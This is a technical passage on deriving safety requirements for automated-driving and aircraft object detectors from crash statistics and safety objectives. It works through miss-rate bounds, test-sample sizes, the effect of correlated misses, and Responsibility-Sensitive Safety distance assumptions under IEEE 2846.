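The term γ<sub>res</sub> covers hazardous situations that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on American crash statistics. *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa, 2007) sorts about 5.9 million police-reported crashes into 37 scenarios, the last of which is "other". The 36 named scenarios cover 99.4% of the crashes, leaving a residual of 0.6%.

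This figure is a share of crashes, so engineers must multiply it by a crash rate before they can enter it in the sum. It also depends on which list of scenarios is used. *Statistics of Light-Vehicle Pre-Crash Scenarios Based on 2011–2015 National Crash Data* (Swanson, Foderaro and colleagues, 2019) uses a newer set of 36 scenarios that covers 89% of police-reported crashes and 94% of fatal ones, so the residual would be 11% or 6%. Salay and colleagues acknowledge assuming that automated vehicles will crash in the same situations as human drivers. Even a complete list of situations would not list every misperception. In the "Lead vehicle stopped" scenario, for example, a perception system can miss the stopped car, place it in the next lane or report that it is moving.

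ISCaP treats all crashes as equally severe, although engineers can run a parallel calculation for each level of severity. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, set separate limits by severity from the start. For collisions with pedestrians, they allow one impact below 10 km/h per 100,000 hours of driving, but only one above 40 km/h per billion hours. Dividing the average time between dangerous encounters by the permitted time between impacts gives the permitted probability of an impact in each encounter. They assume one encounter per 1,000 hours on city roads at 50 km/h, so the vehicle may hit the pedestrian at more than 40 km/h in one encounter in a million. On a highway at 100 km/h, they assume one encounter per 10 million hours, which permits one such impact in every hundred encounters. The permitted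 probability per encounter is therefore ten thousand times higher on the highway, where pedestrians are rare. This makes sense if the aim is to limit total deaths, but the public may find it hard to accept.

### From one situation to a single frame

Within each situation, ISCaP splits the crash probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation, misperceptions}) \times P(\text{misperceptions} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{situation})$$

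The crash rate is the probability that the vehicle crashes once the dangerous sequence of misperceptions has occurred. Engineers can estimate it by injecting such sequences into a simulation, or conservatively set it to 1. They must also show that misperception can cause a crash in this situation only if one of the listed sequences occurs, because otherwise the calculation would omit some crashes.

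Exposure is how often the situation occurs. Salay and colleagues expect it to stay the same when the detector changes, unless the vehicle's driving policy compensates for the detector's weaknesses, for example by avoiding busy roads. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) takes the stricter view that exposure can't be independent of the driving system. This seems right for many situations, since a car that keeps a long distance from the vehicle in front needs to brake hard less often.

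The misperception rate is the factor that the detector's developers can influence. It varies with conditions such as rain, low sun or the colour of a car, so the template divides it further:

$$P(\text{misperceptions} \mid \text{situation}) = \sum_j P(\text{misperceptions} \mid \text{situation, condition } j)\, P(\text{condition } j \mid \text{situation})$$

These viewing conditions affect the sensor data but not how the vehicle moves. Weather records can supply the frequency of rain, and sales figures can supply the frequency of car colours. The conditions must not overlap, and one "nominal" condition covers everything the others leave out.

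The last step goes from sequences to single frames, because a detector test normally consists of single frames. A linking formula gives the probability of a dangerous sequence in terms of the probability of an error in one frame. The test score for that error is

$$m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)} \mathbf{1}\left[C(x) \in \mathit{fMP}(y)\right]$$

x is the sensor input, y is the ground truth, C(x) is the detector's output, N is the number of test frames, and fMP(y) is the set of outputs that contain the dangerous error. The score is the share of frames with that error. Salay and colleagues printed ∉ instead of ∈ in their formula, which would count the frames without the error, but their case study uses the error rate.

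If the situation is a stopped car ahead, this safety-based score does not count a missed cyclist on the pavement. That miss counts in the score for another situation, which has its own test frames and its own share of the budget.

### The stopped car

Salay and colleagues worked through one situation in full. The detector is PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in lidar (laser scanner) point clouds and processes ten frames per second. The vehicle drives at up to 40 km/h in the conditions of the KITTI recordings, a small German city in clear summer daylight. It brakes at 2.01 m/s² in normal driving and 2.86 m/s² in an emergency.

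The vehicle's policy is to brake comfortably and stop 4 m behind a stationary car. At 40 km/h, it has to start braking 34.7 m away. If the stationary car then disappears from the planner's list of objects, the vehicle stops braking and may accelerate. When the car reappears, the vehicle brakes harder to compensate, but if the car was missing for too long, even emergency braking cannot prevent a collision.

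Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to determine that the shortest dangerous interruption is 0.48 s. In this worst case, the interruption starts 19.65 m from the stopped car, and the vehicle accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 m/s² throughout. At ten frames per second, 0.48 s rounds up to 5 frames. The tracker loses the car only after 9 consecutive misses, so a dangerous interruption requires the detector to miss the car at least 9 + 5 = 14 times.

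Comfortable braking from 40 km/h takes about 5.5 s, or 55 frames. If p is the probability of a miss in one frame and the misses are independent, the linking formula is

$$P(\text{at least 14 misses}) \le \sum_{l=14}^{55}\binom{55}{l}p^l(1-p)^{55-l}$$

To measure p, they selected the KITTI frames with a car ahead and divided them into ordinary and crowded scenes. A scene is crowded if it has more than ten objects within 40 m, and they expected more misses there. They then added a margin for sampling error:

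$$p_{\text{upper}} = m + 2.58\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

The factor 2.58 corresponds to a 99% confidence interval.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
| Bound on 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.06 × 10<sup>-3</sup> |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
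| Contribution (product of the last two rows) | 1.12 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 8.86 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. For the crash rate, Salay and colleagues took the cautious value of 1. For the exposure, they assumed a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 m. The vehicle covers 1.11 m per frame at 40 km/h, so one state in 450 is the end of such an approach, an exposure of 0.0022. The result is

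$$1 \times 9.98\times10^{-5} \times 0.0022 = 2.2\times10^{-7}$$

The probability of a crash from missing a stopped car is thus at most 2.2 in 10 million per state. The detector's total is this number plus γ<sub>res</sub>, which Salay and colleagues left open because they analysed only one situation. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reused the case for a camera detector and got a much weaker bound of 5.1 in 10,000, because it counted every missed frame as a crash.

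### Why 67 frames dominate the bound

Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the scenes but contribute 89% of the bound, even though the detector's miss rate was slightly lower in them. This is because the sample is small. The detector missed three cars in 67 frames, a rate of 0.045, but the true rate could be much higher. The margin for sampling error is therefore 0.065, compared with 0.015 for ordinary scenes.

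The linking formula magnifies the difference because the probability of a dangerous sequence, which requires 14 misses, rises steeply with p. The upper bound for crowded scenes is 1.6 times the bound for ordinary ones, but the resulting probability of a dangerous sequence is about 180 times higher.

If the measured rates were exactly right, crowded scenes would contribute less than 1% of the risk, and the total would be about 1.3 × 10<sup>-9</sup> per state. If the team labelled more crowded scenes, bringing the total to 1,479 frames, and the miss rate stayed at 0.045, the bound would fall almost ninefold, from 2.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> to about 2.5 × 10<sup>-8</sup>, with no change to the detector. An overall miss rate would not have shown this, because the 67 crowded frames hardly affect an average over all 1,546.

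The published margin is too small. The formula for p<sub>upper</sub> approximates the binomial distribution by a normal one, which Salay and colleagues consider acceptable for more than 30 frames, but the approximation is poor with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation at the same confidence level gives an upper bound of 0.154 instead of 0.110, which raises the final result to about 3.5 in a million, 16 times the published value.

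Both calculations also treat the test frames as independent samples. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, who tested PointPillars networks on KITTI, object that frames from the same drive show the same cars on the same road. In their view the drive is the independent unit unless someone shows otherwise. Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a limit α takes at least

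$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)} \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}$$

independent units, all free of errors. For a limit of 0.067 this means 44 drives without a single missed car. Patel and Jung had 45 KITTI drives, which they had to divide between tuning and testing, and these were too few to show that their detectors met any of the limits they tried. Their limits concerned false detections, but they recommend the same test for missed objects.

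The test frames must also represent the situation. Salay and colleagues included frames in which the car ahead was moving, and argue that this doesn't affect detection in a single frame. That is plausible for a lidar, but distance does affect detection. In Patel and Jung's KITTI data, 34% of the detections nearer than about 35 m were wrong, compared with 76% of those farther away. Since the vehicle starts braking at 34.7 m, test frames with more distant cars are weak evidence of how well the detector works during braking, and probably make it look worse than it is.

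### One crash in 5,000 kilometres

A probability of 2.2 in 10 million per state adds up quickly, because a vehicle goes through 36,000 states per hour. With two stopped cars per kilometre and a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for each, the bound amounts to one crash per 5,000 km. Bloomfield and colleagues give a rate of 2 crashes per million miles for conventional American vehicles, or one per 800,000 km. The case study therefore does not show that this vehicle is acceptably safe, and Salay and colleagues present it only as a demonstration of the method.

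The true risk could be far below the bound. The linking formula counts any 14 misses during the approach, however scattered, but the tracker loses the car only after nine in a row. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 0.067 per frame, the probability of nine in a row within 55 frames is about one in a billion, some ten thousand times lower than the bound for ordinary scenes. Salay and colleagues knew that many of the sequences they counted are harmless, and suggested using simulation to replace the crash rate of 1 with a more accurate figure.

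Other simplifications make the bound too low. The case study covers only missed cars, and assumes that the vehicle correctly measures the position and speed of every car it detects. It also assumes that the tracker is already following the stopped car when braking should begin. If it isn't, the nine-frame allowance no longer applies. An emergency stop from 40 km/h takes 21.6 m, so a vehicle that is 34.7 m away and has not yet detected the car has about 1.2 s before it must brake. In that case, 12 misses are enough for a crash. The most important simplification is the assumption that misses are independent.

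### How the tracker and the speed limit change the pass mark

So far, the calculation has gone from test results to a crash probability. Engineers can also work backwards from a maximum acceptable crash probability to set the detector's pass mark, the highest acceptable upper bound on its miss rate.

Suppose a company wants its vehicles to crash no more often than conventional ones, at 2 crashes per million miles. In the statistics of Najm and colleagues, "lead vehicle stopped" is the most frequent scenario, with 975,000 crashes or 16% of the total. If the company gives the stopped-car situation the same share of its budget, it can allow about 0.2 such crashes per million km. With two stopped cars per kilometre, this is one crash in 10 million approaches. Solving the linking formula for p gives these pass marks:

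| Tracker loses the car after | Speed limit | Frames in the approach | Misses needed | Pass mark for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 misses | 40 km/h | 55 | 10 | 1.9% |
| 9 misses | 40 km/h | 55 | 14 | 4.5% |
| 13 misses | 40 km/h | 55 | 18 | 7.8% |
| 9 misses | 30 km/h | 41 | 14 | 6.3% |
| 9 misses | 50 km/h | 69 | 14 | 3.5% |

With the original tracker and speed limit, the detector fails in ordinary scenes. Its measured miss rate of 5.2% is above the pass mark of 4.5%, so more test data would probably not help. With a tracker that keeps tracking the car through 13 misses, the same detector passes in ordinary scenes, because its upper bound of 6.7% is below the pass mark of 7.8%. At 30 km/h with the original tracker, the measured rate is low enough but the upper bound is slightly too high, and about twice as many test frames might be enough. In crowded scenes, the upper bound of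 11% is too high in every row.

A tracker that waits longer before dropping an undetected object has a drawback that this table leaves out. It also keeps tracking objects that have moved away or never existed, so the vehicle will brake for them longer and a following driver may run into it. In an ISCaP argument, unnecessary braking is another situation with its own share of the budget, and the engineers would have to recalculate that share before changing the tracker.

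The speed limit affects the pass mark only through the length of the approach. A vehicle that brakes comfortably has slowed to about 29 km/h by the time it is 19.65 m from the stopped car, whether it started at 30, 40 or 50 km/h. The shortest dangerous interruption therefore stays at about 0.48 s, but a faster vehicle brakes for longer, so its detector has more frames in which to collect 14 misses. Part of this effect comes from counting scattered misses as dangerous, so the real effect of speed may be smaller. The table also ignores severity. Under a budget like that of Krook and colleagues, the faster vehicle would face a stricter limit because some of its impacts would be harder.

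When the team retrains the detector, it must remeasure the miss rates, but the test frames, the exposure and the 14-miss threshold remain valid. A change to the tracker or the brakes leaves the measured miss rates valid but changes the pass mark, so a detector that passed before can fail after another team updates the tracker.

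## A worked derivation for an aircraft, and the assumption that errors are independent

The stopped-car example had no official limit on crashes, so its pass marks were based on a rate from accident statistics. Aviation has official limits, called quantitative safety objectives. Each sets the highest acceptable average probability of a dangerous failure, usually per flight hour, and the limit is stricter for failures with worse consequences. For a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, US guidance for small aeroplanes sets the limit at 10<sup>-3</sup> per flight hour, or one failure in 1,000 flight hours.

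Engineers have so far applied these limits only to hardware. The software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Software instead gets a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously the team must work. Schumann's *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications* lists five levels, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety.

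Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, gives a neural network a numerical objective anyway. A trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so it does not fail at random the way a relay does. But the images vary, and wrong answers therefore occur with a certain frequency:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}[f(x)\neq y]\,P(x)$$

Here f(x) is the network's answer to image x, y is the correct answer, and P(x) is how often that image occurs in operation. The failure probability therefore depends on the airport as well as the network, and can change if the same network is used at a foggier airport.

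### From a faulty alert to a missed sign

Pai's example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, adapted from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A camera films the taxiway, and a network checks each image for No Entry signs. If it detects a sign in enough images, the system warns the crew that they are approaching a restricted area. The system can also brake, but Pai analyses only the warning.

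Pai treats a missing warning as a minor failure because the pilots are still looking for signs themselves. This is a disputable safety assumption about the rest of the system. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) assigns a similar sign detector level D if it only informs the pilot, C if it supports cockpit warnings or automatic braking, and B or A if the aircraft taxis by itself. On that scale, Pai's warning system could well belong in level C, which corresponds to major failures and would require a stricter objective.

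A fault tree works downward from an unwanted event to the failures that could cause it. Pai's tree starts with a faulty alert, which the warning display, the alert logic or the braking controller can cause. The controller can go wrong because the sign detector gave it wrong information. The detector can report a sign that does not exist or fail to confirm a real one.

Pai also corrects the earlier tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing while every part of the system is on and available. Learned components typically fail this way, and the crew gets no sign that anything is wrong.

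The allowance for failing to confirm a sign is 4 × 10<sup>-4</sup> per flight, a tenth of what the limit of 10<sup>-3</sup> per hour would permit over an average four-hour flight. Pai halves the allowance because an average flight encounters two No Entry signs, so the detector may miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

### Twelve images in 1.2 seconds

The system has little time to find a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 m/s), and detection starts at most 85 m from the sign. The aircraft covers 46 m in the 3 s the pilot needs to react, and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². This leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 s, for detection, which is enough for 12 images at ten per second.

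Pai requires at least 6 detections among the 12 images, in any order, to confirm a sign. Seven misses therefore lose it.

The numbers depend on the brakes as much as on the network. If a wet taxiway limited deceleration to 4 m/s², the aircraft would need 10 m more to stop, leaving time for only five images. The system could then not collect six detections in time, even with a perfect network.

Pai also explicitly assumes that the camera works normally, that the images arrive uncorrupted and in the right order, and that nothing else in the scene looks like a No Entry sign.

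### From the objective to a recall of 0.9

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If the misses are independent, the probability of losing the sign is

$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The formula reaches the objective of 2 × 10<sup>-4</sup> at p = 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires p to be at most 0.1, where the formula gives 5.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup>, a quarter of the objective. The network therefore needs a recall of at least 0.9. Two of the printed equations have the exponent n − 1 where it should be n − i, but the value of 0.124 agrees with the correct formula.

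The highest acceptable miss rate depends on the confirmation rule:

| Detections needed | Misses that lose the sign | Highest miss rate that meets the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 12 | 6 | 0.083 |
| 6 of 12 | 7 | 0.124 |
| 5 of 12 | 8 | 0.173 |

Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues had required 5 detections and allowed a miss rate of 0.19. According to Pai, they used a Poisson distribution with little justification, though they acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise. The binomial formula gives 4.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup> for their values, twice the objective, so their requirement is too lenient even if all misses are independent.

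Requiring fewer detections makes it easier to confirm real signs, but also easier for false detections to trigger an alert. Pai leaves false detections and misclassified signs to future work and acknowledges that this makes the current requirements too optimistic.

The formula also implies that a small improvement in recall is enough to meet a much stricter objective. If the objective were a hundred times stricter, at 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup>, the highest acceptable miss rate would fall only by half, from 0.124 to about 0.062. A hundredfold gain in safety from a few points of recall deserves suspicion, and this one comes almost entirely from multiplying probabilities that the formula treats as independent.

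Some networks output a number, such as a change of course, instead of detecting objects, so their failures can't be counted as missed objects. For these networks, Dalla Corte's thesis *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (2026) proposes an exceedance rate, the share of outputs whose error is above a threshold. The thesis, written with Leonardo's helicopter division, leaves converting this rate into a failure probability per flight hour for future work.

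### How many test images?

To allow for sampling error, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true value. To keep the difference below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ, testers need

$$\eta \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

samples. Pai chooses δ = 0.001 and sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between the required rate of 0.1 and the limit of 0.124. The result is

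$$\eta \ge \frac{\ln 2000}{2\times 0.012^2} = \frac{7.601}{0.000288} \approx 26{,}393$$

If the network misses the sign in 10% of these images, its true miss rate is below 0.112 with at least 99.9% confidence. The binomial formula then gives at most about 1.0 × 10<sup>-4</sup>, still only half the objective.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution of errors, so it requires many samples. Pai suggests that a normal approximation would require fewer, and with the same tolerance and confidence it requires about 6,800. In both calculations, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of samples.

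Both numbers refer to independent samples. Twelve successive images of one sign do not count as twelve.

### Pai's defence of the independence assumption

During the 1.2 s in which the system takes its 12 images, the aircraft's distance from the sign falls from 85 m to 66 m. The sign grows by less than a third in the image, and the light, the weather and the dirt on the sign stay the same. If one of these causes a miss in the first image, it will probably cause another in the second.

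Pai concedes that the images form a correlated series and that the network's answers are not independent either, but keeps the assumption, arguing that it only serves to set the requirements. To verify them, engineers must use realistic, correlated images and not rely on the binomial formula. Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. Requirements derived from random misses would then be the minimum, and any network that met them would also meet the safety objective.

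Whether this defence works depends on which requirement the engineers verify. Pai's list includes a requirement that the complete component miss a sign in fewer than 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the component meets this requirement on realistic sequences, it meets the objective however its misses are distributed. The recall of 0.9 then contributes nothing to the safety argument, but it is still a useful target for the developers because they can check it long before they have enough sequences to test the complete component.

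The defence fails if the engineers verify only the recall, because a network could miss the same 10% of signs in every image and still have a recall of 0.9, as in the earlier traffic-light example. Assuming that misses are random is not cautious, since persistent misses are far more dangerous at the same recall.

This network would fail another of Pai's requirements, which limits the share of misses in a detection window to 0.187, the mean of the binomial distribution plus one standard deviation. That allows two misses in 12 images. If the limit applies to every window, however, it is much too strict. A network with independent misses at the permitted rate of 0.1 would have three or more misses in 11% of windows, although it takes seven to lose a sign.

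Testing the complete component directly may take little more testing than measuring the recall. If testers can take only one independent image from each approach to a sign, they need 26,393 approaches to test the recall. With about 34,500 approaches and no missed sign, they could show with 99.9% confidence that the component meets the objective, without any assumption about successive images. About 15,000 approaches would be enough for 95% confidence. However, either test fails if the component misses a single sign. A component that misses 5 signs in 100,000, well within the objective, would get through 15,000 approaches without a miss less than half the time.

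### When one miss means that every image is missed

In the most extreme form of dependence, the detector finds an object in every image or in none. The probability of losing the object is then simply the miss rate for one image. The following figures are this reference's own calculations from the published inputs:

| | Misses independent | One miss means all missed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Entry sign, per taxi operation | 5.0 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.10 | about 2,000-fold |
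| Stopped car, bound per approach | 9.98 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 0.070 | about 700-fold |

For the aircraft, the result is 500 times the objective. For the car, weighting the upper bounds on the miss rate by the shares of ordinary and crowded scenes gives 0.973 × 0.067 + 0.043 × 0.110 = 0.070. The vehicle would hit one in 14 stopped cars, which means a crash every 7 km.

Dependence also changes which data the team should collect. Labelling more crowded scenes was the obvious next step because they contributed 89% of the stopped-car bound, but that figure assumes independent misses. With total dependence they contribute 7%, and ordinary scenes contribute the rest.

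In principle, the aircraft's result could be even worse than 1 in 10. If the network missed exactly 7 of the 12 images of each difficult sign and no images of other signs, it could lose up to 17% of signs with an average miss rate of 0.1 (12 × 0.1 / 7). To guarantee the objective for any pattern of misses, the miss rate would have to be below about 0.00012, a recall of about 99.988%.

Real detectors are less extreme. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often find an object in one frame and lose it in the next even when little has moved, so some misses are isolated. But in the MOT16 tracking results, the same people seemed to go undetected in image after image, which suggests that other misses cluster. The degree of dependence presumably lies between the two extremes and differs from detector to detector, so it is important to know how much the aircraft's requirement can tolerate.

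### How short runs of misses affect the result

A simple model of runs is a Markov chain with two states, "detected" and "missed", in which the probability of each state in the next image depends only on the current state. Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, used such a chain to make a simulated car lose sight of the vehicle ahead. They replaced the car's perception software with the error model and separately varied the average duration of each state, up to 10 s, and the long-run share of time in each state, which is all that recall describes. They tested three speeds for the vehicle ahead and ran each experiment at least 30 times to allow for chance.

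The same kind of chain gives a result for the No Entry sign. In this reference's own calculation, the miss rate is 0.1 throughout, so every row describes a network with a recall of 0.9:

| Average run of misses | Chance of another miss after a miss | Signs missed per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 images (independent) | 10% | 0.5 |
| 1.2 images | 17% | 2.4 |
| 1.5 images | 33% | 25 |
| 2 images | 50% | 108 |
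| 5 images | 80% | 573 |
| Every image of the sign | 100% | 1,000 |

The network already fails the objective when the average run grows from 1.1 to 1.2 images. At an average of two images (0.2 s), it misses about 54 times as many signs as the objective permits. *PEM* (2023), which also notes that the usual scores ignore the length of detection gaps, suggests that long gaps may be slightly more worrying than sporadic ones. Under a rule that counts misses in a short window, long gaps are much more worrying.

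Testers can estimate the second column from video test sets by looking at what happens in the image after each miss.

### Objects that a detector always misses

The Markov chain treats all signs alike, but some objects are harder to detect than others. Salay and colleagues propose separate formulas for different causes of error. If rain makes a detector misplace an oncoming car, they consider it reasonable to treat the errors in successive frames as independent. If the car's reflective surface causes the error, the error will recur in every frame because the surface does not change. They also suggest one formula for typical cars and another for unusual ones, though their case study uses a single formula for all cars.

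The system fails every time it meets an object that the detector always misses, so the share of such objects adds almost directly to the failure probability. In the aircraft example, independent misses use up 0.5 of the permitted 2 failures in 10,000, so at most 1.5 signs in 10,000 can be ones that the network never detects. These would account for only about 0.15% of all its misses. If the detector never recognised the shape of one stopped car in 1,000, the stopped-car bound would rise elevenfold.

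Such rare objects hardly affect recall. To find them, testers have to group the misses by individual sign or car and look for objects the network missed in most of the images of them.

### Leaving time to the tracker, or adding a second network

*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the Swiss company Daedalean, deliberately restricts the network to single images and leaves everything that depends on time to conventional tracking and filtering software. Its performance guarantees for the network hold only if the test data and operational data are independent samples from the same range of conditions.

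This division makes the network easier to test, and a good filter can bridge a short gap in detections. But the filter's designers still have to assume how likely one network error is to follow another. Pai's rule of 6 detections in 12 images is a very simple filter, and it works well only if misses rarely come in runs.

A second network can help if it fails on different images from the first. The runway sign classifier has two networks of different designs. Different people wrote them in different programming languages, and the team trained each on images from a different flight simulator, because a shared data set could give both networks the same weaknesses. A monitor withholds the result unless both networks report the same kind of sign in roughly the same place.

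This rule protects against wrong reports but not against missed signs, since a miss by either network suppresses a correct detection. If one detection were enough, two networks that each had a miss rate of 10% would both miss the sign in 1% of images, assuming their misses were independent. If both tended to miss the same faded signs, the figure could be as high as 10%. Engineers can check which figure is closer by running both networks on the same image sequences and counting how often they miss the same sign.

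## Models of driving: which road users a detector must not miss

The derivations for the stopped car and the No Entry sign each started from a single object that obviously mattered. In traffic, a detector must handle dozens of objects at once, and testers who want to count only the dangerous misses need a rule to identify them. Whether a miss is dangerous depends on what the missed road user might do next. Formal models of safe driving consist largely of assumptions about such behavior, and several research groups have turned these models into rules for perception tests.

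### The safe distance behind another car

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the self-driving company Mobileye proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No vehicle can rule out every collision, since a car in the middle lane of a full motorway can do nothing if its neighbours steer into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee only that the vehicle never causes a collision and that it drives carefully enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by others, a standard based on the legal duty of care. The vehicle must not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly, insist on its right of way or drive carelessly where its view is limited. It must also avoid any collision that it can avoid without causing another.

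Not running into the car in front requires a safe distance. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes hard while the rear car is accelerating, and the rear car takes a moment to react. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

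Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ at most, and afterwards it brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ at least. The front car brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

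If the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must give the "proper response", which is to start braking within ρ seconds, by at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction, from one safe moment to the next, that a car that always does this never hits the car in front, provided that the front car keeps to its braking limit and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeated the proof with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and also proved that the rule is optimal for cars driving one behind the other.

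The proof assumes that the rear car has accurate values for the gap and both speeds. If its detector misses the front car, the rear car does not identify the situation as dangerous and does not start to brake. The safe distance can therefore serve as a rule for testing, under which a missed car matters if it is closer than $d_{\min}$. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* uses RSS this way to mark the zones in which its score penalises missed objects.

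### A car missed at 52 metres

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds within 1 s, accelerates by at most 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Then

$$d_{\min} = 20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ m}$$

The result depends on how hard the engineers expect the front car to brake:

| Assumed maximum braking of the front car | Safe distance | Is a car missed at 52 m a safety error? |
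|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 48.2 m | No |
| 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | Yes |
| 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | Yes |
| No limit (it stops instantly) | 81.5 m | Yes |

The detector's output is the same in every row. Two laboratories could test one detector on the same recordings and disagree about which of its misses are dangerous, even if neither made a mistake. If they had not written down the braking limits they assumed, they would struggle to find out why they disagreed.

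The safety error in the second row is real if cars sometimes brake at 8 m/s². In the worst case, a vehicle that follows at 48.2 m because its engineers assumed braking of 6 m/s² would hit such a car at about 29 km/h.

Assumptions about the vehicle itself matter just as much. If it can brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the safe distance behind a car that brakes at 8 m/s² falls to 36.3 m, and the miss at 52 m is harmless. The response time includes the time the detector needs. At ten images per second, each additional image the detector needs to find the car adds a tenth of a second to the response time and about 3.3 m to the safe distance.

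The distances are much longer for oncoming traffic. If a car approaches in the vehicle's own lane, RSS assumes both will brake after the response time. If both are travelling at 20 m/s and brake at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 163 m. Under RSS, the driver on the wrong side is expected to brake harder, which would shorten this distance.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in choosing the values. Assuming a high limit on the front car's braking is rarely wrong but makes the vehicle drive very defensively. With no limit, the vehicle would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and normal traffic would be impossible. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another.

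### What IEEE 2846 requires a model to assume

When RSS appeared, each company could choose both its own list of assumptions and their values. The standard IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022) sets a minimum for the list by specifying which behaviours of other road users a safety model must consider in a set of common driving situations. RSS is one such model, and a companion paper (IEEE, 2023) describes how several models use the assumptions.

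The behaviours must be "reasonably foreseeable". In slides on the final draft, IEEE (2022) defined this as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". One example in the slides is whether a driver would expect a pedestrian on the pavement to leap sideways into the road at any moment.

The slides list seven situations. The vehicle may be driving behind another road user, beside one, between two, or towards an oncoming one. It may meet a pedestrian or cyclist crossing the road, or approach an intersection with or without a clear view of the other traffic. For each situation and type of road user, the working group considered the quantities that describe motion and kept those that could bring the road user closer to the vehicle. When the vehicle is following a car, the only quantity kept is the front car's maximum braking. For a pedestrian crossing the road,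 the list is longer and includes speed, response time and how quickly the pedestrian changes direction.

Each assumption has the form of a bound, such as

$$\beta^{lon}(t) \le \beta^{lon}_{max}$$

where $\beta^{lon}$ is the braking of the road user ahead. This is the same quantity as $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ in RSS. The slides leave the bounds as symbols, and they mention only two numbers that regulators had already adopted. German rules allow a vehicle to assume that cars ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which corresponds to the third row of the table above. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping treats any braking by the automated vehicle above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

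IEEE 3321-2024, published in April 2025, later gave guidance on choosing these values (IEEE, 2025). It covers how to identify the situations and road users that apply in a given operational design domain (ODD), how to choose values for them, and how to update those values as a situation develops. For example, a pedestrian who has turned towards the kerb may justify a different bound from one who is walking along the pavement. Engineers are then supposed to validate the values by comparing how their safety model performs with them against a performance target.

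IEEE has approved an amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, and lists it as awaiting publication. Its scope is nearly the same as the original's. According to IEEE's working group, both documents leave out perception errors, and neither guarantees that the overall system is safe. Engineers who comply with IEEE 2846 will therefore have a list of assumptions about other road users, but they will still have to derive the requirement for their detector themselves.

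### Bounds from three hours of traffic

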